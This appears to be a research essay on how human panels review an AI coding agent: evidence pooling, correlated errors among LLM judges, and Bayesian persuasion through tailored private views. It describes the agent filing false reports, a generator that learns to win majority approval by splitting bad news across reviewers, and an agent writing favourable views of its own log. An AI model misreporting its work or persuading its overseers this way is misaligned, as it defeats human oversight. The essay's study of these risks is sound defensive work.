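Each reviewer is right to approve the system on their own evidence, but their combined evidence should lead them to refuse it. Voting doesn't reveal this, because both reviewers vote to approve, and averaging doesn't either, because the average of their two 40% estimates is still 40%. A third reviewer with another independent piece of evidence would also vote to approve, even though the three pieces together raise the probability to 73%.

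The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore leans towards guilty, although the group has three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

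Suppose the odds of guilt start even and each fact doubles or halves them. Each person reaches odds of 2 to 1 for guilt. Someone who wrongly treated the three opinions as independent would multiply their odds and get 8 to 1, an 89% probability of guilt. The five facts together give odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

Reviewers can be too relaxed if they ignore the differences in their evidence. They can also be too confident when they overlook how much of it overlaps. They can't tell from the verdicts alone which mistake they are making.

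### Why exchanging conclusions can fail

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those updated probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have very different evidence. This seems to suggest that reasonable people only need to tell each other what they think to settle a disagreement.

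The proof starts with all the situations that are possible given what the two people commonly know. These can be sorted into groups, where the first person can't tell apart the situations within a group. She would give the same probability in every group, say 40%, because otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability across all the situations must then be 40% too. By the same argument, the second person's probability must equal the probability across this same set of situations, so it is also 40%.

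The theorem assumes that both people start with the same prior and update it perfectly, and that each knows the other does so. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. He also thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they simply have different priors.

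His coin example shows that a probability alone doesn't tell a colleague how much evidence is behind it. Two people start out thinking that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. If one of them sees a single toss land heads, her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. It is also 2/3 if she instead sees three heads in four tosses. If the other person has seen one head in four separate tosses, the pooled probability should be 3/7 if she saw one toss and 1/2 if she saw four, but he can't tell which is right if she only reports "two thirds".

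In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how two people could reach agreement by taking turns stating a probability. Each person works out what evidence could have led to the other's probability, then revises their own and states it. If both start with the same prior and each could have learned only finitely many things, they will agree after a finite number of rounds. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

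A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses dice to show how two people can agree without learning what the other saw. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Alice says the chance is 1/6, and Bob agrees. Repeating these estimates would teach them nothing, because each would say 1/6 whatever they had rolled. If Alice instead says she rolled a six, Bob knows whether their numbers match.

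Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, because an exact probability usually reveals the evidence behind it. If the dice were slightly uneven, Alice's probability would be 17.0% after a six and 16.8% after some other number, and Bob could work out her roll. In the earlier example, a reviewer who hears "40%" and knows that her colleague started from 25% can infer that he found evidence that doubled the odds. But this requires exact numbers and a listener who can infer the evidence from them. A colleague who only says "I'd approve it" reveals that his probability is below 50%, which would also be true if he had found nothing.

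Two people can exchange exact probabilities and still not learn whether they saw the same thing. In another example from the review, a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and nobody knows which side. The coin is flipped twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, and neither knows whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. They should become 99% sure if they saw different flips, but stay at 90% if they saw the same one. If they exchange only probabilities, both end up at about 94% and stay there.

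Two reviewers who both mention "the time it deleted a file" may be worried about the same incident or two different ones. They can find out in seconds by comparing run numbers.

An investigator who later reads only the reviewers' verdicts would also learn little about how well they reasoned. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people. The only exception is an exchange in which one person claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people state 25% a total of four times and then both move to 75%. Most of the repetitions were informative because they ruled out evidence that would have led the speaker to say 0% or 100%. This is another reason to log each reviewer's reasoning along with the verdict.

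### Groups that talk about what everyone knows

People who meet to discuss a decision don't necessarily share their evidence. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option, but each member's share of it points to a worse one.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two candidates each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member saw all the information. In the rest, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the group as a whole had all eight. The researchers had warned everyone that other members of their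 group might have different information.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In those groups, discussion slightly reduced A's support, from 25% to 20% of members in one version and from 21% to 17% in another. In the second version, members started out divided between the two weaker candidates, and the researchers had expected this disagreement to bring out more facts, but it didn't help. The few groups that chose A all had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

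Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member of a group of three has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 66% (1 − 0.7³) for a fact that all three know. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already known those points.

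Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had everything. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report from the same analysis that decision quality correlated at 0.56 with the share of unique facts a group mentioned, but at only 0.25 with the proportion of the discussion spent on unique facts. A group therefore seems to gain more from mentioning every fact once than from discussing a few at length.

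*Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found the same habit in professionals. Teams of three physicians discussed two invented cases. They were more likely to mention a fact, and mentioned it earlier, if all three of them had it.

Most reviewers of an AI system would be in a similar position. Everybody on the panel knows that the agent is popular and saves time, but only the account manager knows about the 30%. The experiments are a reasonable guide to what might happen to her figure, though she has more reason to mention it than a student given facts about an invented candidate. The experiments don't apply to the agent's 12 false reports, because nobody on the panel has seen them and so nobody can share them.

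### What helps

The order in which reviewers share facts and preferences matters a great deal. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% solved it when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. "Are we all happy to keep it?" is therefore a bad way to open a meeting, because it asks for preferences before anyone has shared facts.

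Their review of earlier research also lists what other experimenters have tried:

- Making groups answer to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of facts nor the decision. A reviewer who expects to face the board may therefore still keep quiet about a figure.
- Assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unique facts but didn't improve decisions.
- Having the group rank all the options, or telling members who knew what, improved both. A review tool could do the latter by marking facts that appear on only one person's screen.

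Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the groups' exchange of facts and their decisions. The method may be especially useful to reviewers because it can lead them to ask about things nobody has looked at. For example, they could easily imagine that the safeguard failed because the agent didn't report what it did, and they would then look for false reports.

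A devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, can also help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with one made better decisions than groups without, but had more personal conflict.

Sharing facts is not enough if people don't change their minds. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even after sharing all their information, because members judge new facts by how well they fit their first opinion. This is a serious problem for the view-exchange test. The engineering manager could see all his colleagues' figures, dismiss them because he saw his own chart first, and appear to have different values.

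### Experiments with AI facilitators

Two recent experiments tested whether an AI model can help a group pool its information, and they had different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event. Each member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, drawing in quiet members and keeping track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than unaided groups, a moderate effect (0.61 standard deviations). Every member added something new in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unaided groups.

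The groups with GPT-4o made no better decisions than the unaided groups. The best city won in 23% of them and in 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had just counted the good and bad points raised in their own discussions, 63% would have chosen the best city. The necessary facts were often already in the chat, so most of the failures seem to have come from how people weighed them.

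*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 138 groups of three choosing among candidates for a faculty job. After each message in the chat, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It stepped in only if one of the scores was above 70 out of 100. It didn't know the candidates' ratings.

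All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the unaided groups and 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5. The result with GPT-5 was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This is the closest experiment so far to reviewers with personal AI tools, and it shows that private help doesn't have to harm a group's decision. But the private messages were about the discussion and didn't give each member a different picture of the candidates, as a bespoke view would.

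People liked the shared facilitator better. Some who got private messages complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member". Only groups with the shared facilitator revealed significantly more of the private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. Córdova and colleagues' participants started out favouring different candidates, so they had no shared wrong answer to overcome. They also knew to pick the winner by counting "exceptional" ratings, and earned a bonus only if all three chose correctly. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from better coordination. Reviewers of an AI system have no such rule, so Alsobay and colleagues' result is the safer one to plan for.

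Leaving the exchange to the reviewers' AI tools may not solve the problem either. *Consilience (2026)* reports that groups of AI models make many of the same mistakes as people when each model has only part of the information.

### How US courts treat summaries

Courts also have to make decisions based on more documents than anyone can read. US federal courts distinguish between a summary that counts as evidence and an aid that only helps people understand the evidence.

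Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Summaries to Prove Content*, covers the first kind. If a fraud case involves 50,000 bank transfers, for example, one side can use a table of totals to prove what they contain. It doesn't have to put the transfers into evidence, but it must let the other parties examine or copy them at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order it to produce them in court. According to the drafting committee's note, such a summary may be the only evidence about the documents that a jury sees, so the judge must make sure all parties get a fair chance to evaluate it. The judge may exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative.

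Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram a lawyer uses to explain testimony. An aid is not evidence, and the jury can't have it while deliberating unless all parties consent or the judge allows it for good cause. But it should go into the court's record when practicable, so that others can later see what the jury saw.

The rule took effect in December 2024, as Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) note in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*. Before then, judges had been mixing up the two categories, and some had told juries that a Rule 1006 summary was "not evidence".

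Reviewers could make the same distinction. The table that splits violations by customer could count as evidence, because anyone with access can recount the runs behind it. The engineering manager's chart, with its caption "Down 75% since week 1", is argumentative and should count only as an illustration. Rule 1006 also applies only to summaries of admissible material. By analogy, a summary of the agent's own reports is no better as evidence than the reports, some of which are false.

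Access to the originals protects people in court because the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The three reviewers may all be busy and on good terms, so one of them should have the job of checking the originals. The account manager can't open other customers' runs, so she would need someone with wider access, such as the auditor, to check the 0.8% for her.

### A procedure for reviewers

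Together, the experiments and the court rules suggest the following procedure, which reviewers should use even if they seem to agree:

1. Before the meeting, each reviewer privately writes down an estimate of the risk, the highest risk they would accept, and the facts behind their estimate, with run numbers.
2. At the meeting, they share the facts before anyone gives an opinion, starting with facts that only one person has.
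3. They compare run numbers to see which facts come from the same incidents.
4. They treat a view as evidence only if someone other than its owner has checked it against the runs. Other views are illustrations.
5. They imagine that their decision has failed, list the likely reasons, and look up any facts they are missing.
6. Each privately writes down a new estimate and limit.
7. If they still disagree, they find out whether the estimates or the limits differ.

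Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Sharing facts before opinions has the most direct experimental support and takes almost no time. Checking views against the runs takes much longer, so reviewers might do it only for figures that could change the decision.

If the estimates still differ at the last step, the reviewers should look for evidence or past experience that someone hasn't mentioned. If only the limits differ, more evidence is unlikely to help. The organisation may have set a limit before anyone knew which side it would favour. If not, whoever has to answer for the decision should choose one, and the file should include the engineering manager's objection and his reasons.

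## Whether separate views make reviewers more independent or easier to sway

When reviewers write down estimates from their own views before they meet, they are relying on each other to make different mistakes. Separate views might help with this, because a flaw in one reviewer's view may not appear in the others. But they also let whoever controls the views show each reviewer the facts most likely to persuade them.

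### The case for independence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose three reviewers each reach the right verdict on 80% of systems, and one reviewer's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

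If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

When everyone reads the same summary, a mistake in it reaches everyone, as happened with the false screen at Bybit. If the three reviewers had separate summaries and only the auditor's were wrong, his colleagues would outvote him.

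Independence can make up for some loss of accuracy. Three independent reviewers who are each right about 71% of the time do as well as three who are right 80% of the time but always err together. A bespoke view could therefore be somewhat worse than a carefully designed common view and still lead to better verdicts. If it pushed the reviewers' accuracy much below 71%, the panel would do better with the common view.

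### One generator behind three screens

Separate views can still share a fault. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, argue that whether opinions are independent depends on the network of causes behind them. Three views from one generator share a model, standing instructions and a record.

Suppose the generator misleads all three reviewers in 10% of cases, perhaps because its instructions call for short pages and it always drops the same kind of incident. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall if each is right in 8/9 of the other cases, independently of the others. The majority is then right in 96.6% of those other cases and in none of the misleading ones, so it is right in 0.9 × 0.966, or about 87%, of all cases.

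| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | Generator misleads everyone in 10% of cases | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% | 80% |

Adding reviewers can't raise the chance of a correct verdict above 90%. Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury with shared evidence grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the law demands enough certainty, even a very large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

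Even generators from three different suppliers would share the record, including its 12 false reports.

### How often different AI models make the same mistake

An organisation could still give each reviewer a generator that uses a different company's model. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail on different cases, and recent measurements are discouraging.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and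 this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same link with accuracy among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Buying the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore add less variety than expected.

A vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

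Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority counted as the right answer. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

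k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

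The test included many sentences that people disagree about, but on the 179 easiest items the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In the invented example of a generator that misleads everyone in 10% of cases, the reviewers' errors correlate at about 0.44, so the example isn't extreme.

Comparing tools in pairs can miss the worst failures, where every tool fails at once. Suppose three tools each fail half of a set of tests, and any two of them fail together on a quarter. All three might never fail on the same test, or they might do so on a quarter of the tests, with the same figures for pairs. Chen (2026) makes this point in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and shows that no vote among models can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is how often they are all wrong at once. Across 67 models, β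 was 5.2% on a set of competition maths problems, though that is only 17 problems. On science questions without multiple-choice options, it was 12.7%.

#### Variety or accuracy

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why variety may help less than people expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two tools accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

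p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each tool accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims pass both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving each tool's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%, so improving accuracy helps more here than adding variety.

The researchers tested pairs from 15 openly available models, using simple programs that detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of program, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

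They also propose a check that works when nobody knows the right answer. An organisation can show each tool a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent reported every violation" and "the agent left some violations unreported". A tool that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and if two tools both accept both, they share a mistake. But the check misses a shared mistake when both tools accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Depending on the method, the check could identify from 5% to 78% of the shared errors.

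All these studies had models answer questions with known answers. None had people read views that the models wrote, and people can notice a tool's mistakes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models, though the estimate comes from sampling the labels people gave, not from real panels. Still, an organisation that wants independent reviewers should probably rely more on the reviewers' own reading of the runs than on buying three different tools.

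### Giving reviewers opposed cases on purpose

Another way to use differences between models is to show a reviewer two models that disagree. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* by asking people to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine and which came from writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. An AI model judged each review and got 8 of the 20 wrong.

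The 178 participants were in four groups. The first saw only the verdict. The second also saw highlighted words that supported it. The third saw those words and then a second model's opposite verdict, with its own highlighted words. The fourth saw the words that counted for and against the verdict according to the first model alone.

People who saw the second model's case accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong verdicts than people who saw only the supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw both sides from one model, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result. Disagreement between two models seems to be a stronger warning than one model listing its own doubts.

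Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, so people may have caught more of the AI's mistakes but lost some of that gain by doubting it when it was right. The test also favored the method, because the researchers chose reviews on which the two models disagreed. With only two possible verdicts, the second model was right whenever the first was wrong. In ordinary use, both models could make the same mistake, and there would then be no dissent to show. The experiment covered a single task, and participants didn't have to reach decisions together.

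Each participant in the dissenting group saw both cases, so the result is a reason to show every reviewer the arguments for keeping and for removing the agent. It doesn't support splitting the arguments so that each reviewer sees only one side.

#### Variety by design and tailoring to taste

Views can differ because someone planned useful differences, or because a generator learned what each reviewer likes. In the first case, an organisation might have one reviewer start with violations by customer, another with weekly rates, and a third with a comparison of the agent's reports with its actions. It chooses these starting points to cover different ways the agent could be unsafe, and all three reviewers know their colleagues are looking at something else.

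If views were tailored to each reviewer's taste, the generator would show the engineering manager trends because he tends to read trends. His view would then probably leave out whatever he tends to miss. Planned views are assigned to places on the panel, so if he and the auditor swapped places, they would also swap views. With tailored views, they would each keep the same kind of view as before.

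Reviewers may make the same mistakes even when each view is tailored to its reviewer's taste. If all three reviewers like the agent and would rather not cancel it, a generator that pleases each of them will err towards approval in all three views. They would then count as nearly one reviewer in Condorcet's calculation, even though their screens look different.

### How an honest test can get unsafe systems approved

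Somebody who controls what reviewers see can influence them without lying. The standard model of this comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which describes a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but has to report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

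The same arithmetic applies to an operator who wants approval for an AI system. Out of 100 systems like this one, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. A reviewer approves if she thinks the system is at least 50% likely to be safe, so without further information she refuses. If the operator ran a perfect test, the reviewer would approve only the 30 safe systems.

The operator does better with a test that is lenient in just the right amount:

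- All 30 safe systems pass.
- Of the 70 unsafe systems, 30 pass and 40 fail.

Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the reviewer's belief that a system is safe from 30% to 50%, which is just enough for her to approve it. The operator gets approval 60% of the time, although only 30% of the systems are safe. The reviewer knows the test is lenient and hasn't made a mistake in her reasoning.

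The operator can't get a single reviewer to approve more than 60% of systems. Her estimates of the chance that a system is safe must average to the 30% she started with. She estimates 50% for the 60% of systems that pass the test and 0% for the 40% that fail, which gives that average. If the test passed one more unsafe system, her estimate after a pass would fall below 50% and she would refuse every system.

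A stricter reviewer limits the damage. If she needs to be 75% sure a system is safe, the operator can get only 10 unsafe systems approved along with the 30 safe ones, and the approval rate drops to 40%.

The model assumes that the reviewer knows the test's design and that the operator can't hide the result, which protects her a great deal. A reviewer who wrongly thought only safe systems could pass would approve every system that passed, however lenient the test. But real reviewers also have evidence the operator doesn't control, which makes them harder to persuade than the model suggests.

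### Private messages to a panel

If three reviewers decide by majority and the operator sends them all the same message, they believe the same thing and vote the same way, so approval stays at 60%. The operator has persuaded all three to approve each of the 30 unsafe systems that pass, when two would have been enough.

With private messages, the operator can use that third vote elsewhere. Each message is now a view that looks either favourable or unfavourable, and the operator chooses who gets which:

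| System | Out of 100 | Auditor | Account manager | Engineering manager | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | Approves |
| Unsafe | 15 | Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | Approves |
| Unsafe | 15 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | Approves |
| Unsafe | 15 | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable | Approves |
| Unsafe | 25 | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Refuses |

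Each reviewer gets a favourable view for 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems, so a favourable view still means a 50% chance that the system is safe. Each reviewer is as well informed as before and still follows the evidence, but the panel now approves 75 of 100 systems, 45 of them unsafe.

The three original views of the coding agent have the same pattern, though nobody planned it. The account manager sees the alarming 30% while the other two reviewers see reassuring figures, so a majority vote would overrule her.

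Larger panels make this worse. With five reviewers, the operator needs three votes and can use private messages to get approval 80% of the time. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 90%. This is the reverse of Condorcet's result, because the operator arranges the reviewers' mistakes to do the most harm.

Economists have studied private messages in more general settings. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) works out the best policy for a sender who gives each person a private signal about a product and cares about who adopts it. Private messages may also be easier to design than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) cites a proof that a computer can find a private scheme efficiently when a proposal needs a set number of votes, whereas even approximating the best public scheme can be intractable.

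#### Requiring all three to approve

If approval must be unanimous, the operator needs all three votes to get an unsafe system approved. Each reviewer can receive a favourable view of at most 30 unsafe systems, so the panel approves at most 30 and the total returns to 60%. Private messages no longer give the operator an advantage.

Requiring unanimity blocks many safe systems when reviewers make honest mistakes. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority approves 10.4% of unsafe systems, while a unanimous panel approves only 0.8%. But the unanimous panel approves just 51% of safe systems, compared with 89.6% for the majority. Unanimity makes more sense where a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal. A higher standard of proof can provide some of the same protection. If each reviewer had to be 75% sure, private messages would raise approval under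 majority rule from 40% to 45%, a gain of 5 percentage points rather than 15.

### Comparing screens

The simplest defence is for the reviewers to show each other their views. In the 75% scheme, all three have favourable views only when the system is safe. A single unfavourable view therefore shows that the system is unsafe, and the panel would approve only the 30 safe systems.

An operator who expected the reviewers to compare screens would go back to one lenient test for everybody and get 60%. Comparing screens therefore removes the advantage of private messages, but the operator still benefits from designing the test.

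Whether the defence works depends on which reviewers compare views. If two members of a panel of three always share their views, they have the same information and vote the same way. Their two votes are a majority, so the operator is back to 60%. In a panel of five, one such pair isn't a majority, and the operator can still get 80% by treating the pair as a unit. For example, the operator could win over the pair and one other reviewer for 30 of the unsafe systems, and the three reviewers outside the pair for 20 more.

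*Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) studies networks in which people see their direct neighbours' messages, and finds that the sender often keeps its full gain despite this limited sharing. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) examines arrangements between fully public and fully private messages. If one person sees everything another sees, the sender has less room to push the two people's beliefs in opposite directions. Informal conversations between two reviewers may therefore protect a large panel less than a meeting where everyone shares their views.

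Reviewers have to share the unfavourable facts too, and in meetings people often leave out what only one of them knows. A tool that displays everyone's views side by side would not depend on the account manager to mention those facts.

Comparing screens doesn't have to cost the reviewers their independence, as long as each has already written down a verdict.

### Reasoning about the deciding vote

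In theory, a reviewer could defeat the 75% scheme without talking to anyone. Her vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree. If the system is safe, everyone has a favourable view, so the other two agree. If they disagree, one of them must have an unfavourable view, which means the system is unsafe. She should therefore vote against it even if her own view is favourable.

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, also find that under the best private scheme for persuading people who simply vote according to their own message, voting this way isn't in anyone's interest. The operator's 75% thus depends on reviewers not thinking about what their colleagues might have seen.

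Few reviewers are likely to make this calculation in a meeting. It is also a poor defence by itself, because if all three voted against the system whenever they saw a favourable view, they would also reject every safe system. But a reviewer can ask a simpler version of the question: "If a colleague objected to this, what would they have seen that I haven't?"

An operator may also be able to weaken this kind of reasoning when some reviewers are easier to convince than others. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, give the example of a hiring committee that wants its department to accept a candidate. A public argument has to convince the department member whose vote completes the majority, which leaves the more easily persuaded members surer than they need to be. With private messages, the committee can give those members weaker evidence, which helps it win over members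 who are harder to convince. A different majority forms each time, and a voter can't tell which one she belongs to, so she learns less from thinking about when her vote matters.

In *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), voters differ in how much they personally lose by voting for the proposal. When the proposal is wrong, the people who vote for it tend to be those who lose least by doing so. On the coding-agent panel, that might be the engineering manager, who has little to lose by approving his own team's agent and could lose a lot by rejecting it. An earlier version, *Pivotal Persuasion* (2018), also finds that the sender can't be certain of success if none of the voters, deciding alone, would have approved without persuasion.

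These are mathematical results about ideal voters who know how the sender designed the messages. They show that separation can give a sender more power, but they don't measure how much power a real view generator has over real reviewers.

### A generator that learns to persuade

A view generator could drift towards such a scheme without anybody intending it. Suppose its developer tests many versions and keeps those whose users are most likely to approve the system they are reviewing, perhaps because the developer takes approvals as a sign that the views are clear and useful. A version that shows the bad news to everybody will get fewer approvals than one that shows it to a single reviewer, even if everything both versions show is true, so the developer will tend to keep the second.

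The effect depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward is each reviewer's own approval or star rating, training encourages the generator to reassure each reviewer separately, but not to single out two of them. If the reward is the panel's final decision, such as a renewed contract, a version of the generator that wins two votes out of three scores as well as one that wins all three. Training favours the pattern in the 75% scheme only in this second case.

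This is a prediction from the model, and an experiment would have to test it. The first step is plausible because language models already tend to agree more with people whose profiles they can see. The second step would require a developer to collect panel decisions and train on them, which is less common than collecting ratings.

The generator has a conflict of interest whenever the people who choose its instructions, training data or measure of success benefit from an approval, regardless of whether the software has goals of its own. This includes an operator who supplies the auditor's tool and a vendor whose fee depends on the operator's satisfaction. Training the generator on whether its views later proved accurate would be safer than training it on approvals, though a view's accuracy may take months to establish and may never be clear.

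### When the system under review writes the views

The conflict is sharpest when the agent produces the reviewers' views of its own work, as it apparently did for the developer who asked for a diagram of a large code change. The reviewer then loses a protection that Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes. Their prosecutor chooses an investigation before he knows the result and has to report whatever it finds. An agent that reads its own log before writing the page already knows the result when it chooses what to show.

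If the agent can produce a favourable page whatever the log contains, that page is no evidence of safety. A reviewer who understands this keeps their estimate at 30% and refuses approval, while one who trusts the page approves all 100 systems. Views the agent writes itself can be useful only if something outside its control makes them depend on what the log contains.

The agent could also mislead reviewers without intending to. If it edited a protected file because it misunderstood its permissions, it may describe the edit as permitted for the same reason, and the view would repeat the mistake the reviewer was supposed to catch.

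Using a different model as the generator may only partly solve this. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company, but models from other companies also benefited. Scores were inflated because when both models made the same mistake, the judge counted the wrong answer as right.

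An independent generator keeps the agent from controlling the review, but it may still share some of the agent's blind spots. For runs that could decide the case, at least one reviewer should therefore look at what the agent did before reading any model's account of it.

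## Which parts of a review screen to fix and which to generate

An organisation worried that a model might persuade reviewers privately could ban generated views and give every reviewer the same dashboard. It could also let the model generate each reviewer's entire screen and trust reviewers to compare what they see. Or it could keep part of the screen the same for everyone and generate the rest, but it would have to decide which parts to fix.

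### The case for temporary interfaces

Designers have traditionally put great care into each interface because building one was expensive. In *The Interface of Theseus*, Bernstein (2026) argues that this is about to change. He borrows a comparison of the ordinary interface to a dinner plate, which stays the same whatever food is on it. Once coding agents can build software in moments, he expects people to get a new interface for each task and discard it afterwards. For example, someone choosing between two laptops might get a simulation of how smoothly their favourite game would run on each.

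Bernstein's best argument is that a generated interface can bring together information from separate applications, such as a Slack discussion, the code it concerns and a to-do list. A reviewer could see the agent's log next to the customer's complaints and the files that changed, even if no dashboard designer had planned that combination. Bernstein accepts that such interfaces will break established rules of good design. He replies, following the software writer Joel Spolsky, that people put up with the confusing file-sharing program Napster because it was so useful.

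Designers would then shape the generators, for example by writing guidelines for them, and might never see the screens that users get, which is a serious weakness in oversight. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUIDE* that designers can judge a generator only from samples, which may differ from what users later see. If a generator leaves out a decisive fact in 1% of views, a designer who inspects 100 samples has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none of the faulty views. Lee and colleagues' tool learns from a designer's corrections and compares new screens with reference screenshots. This helps with style, but a screenshot can't show that a fact is missing.

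### Microsoft's adaptive menus

*Against Generative UI* (Okopnyi, Nordberg and Guribye, 2024) is one critique of the idea. Bernstein cites it and also sets out a sceptical case himself, which is that people learn to use a familiar tool without thinking about it and can't do that if it keeps changing. He writes that the moving staircases at Hogwarts are amazing to look at but not much use for getting anywhere.

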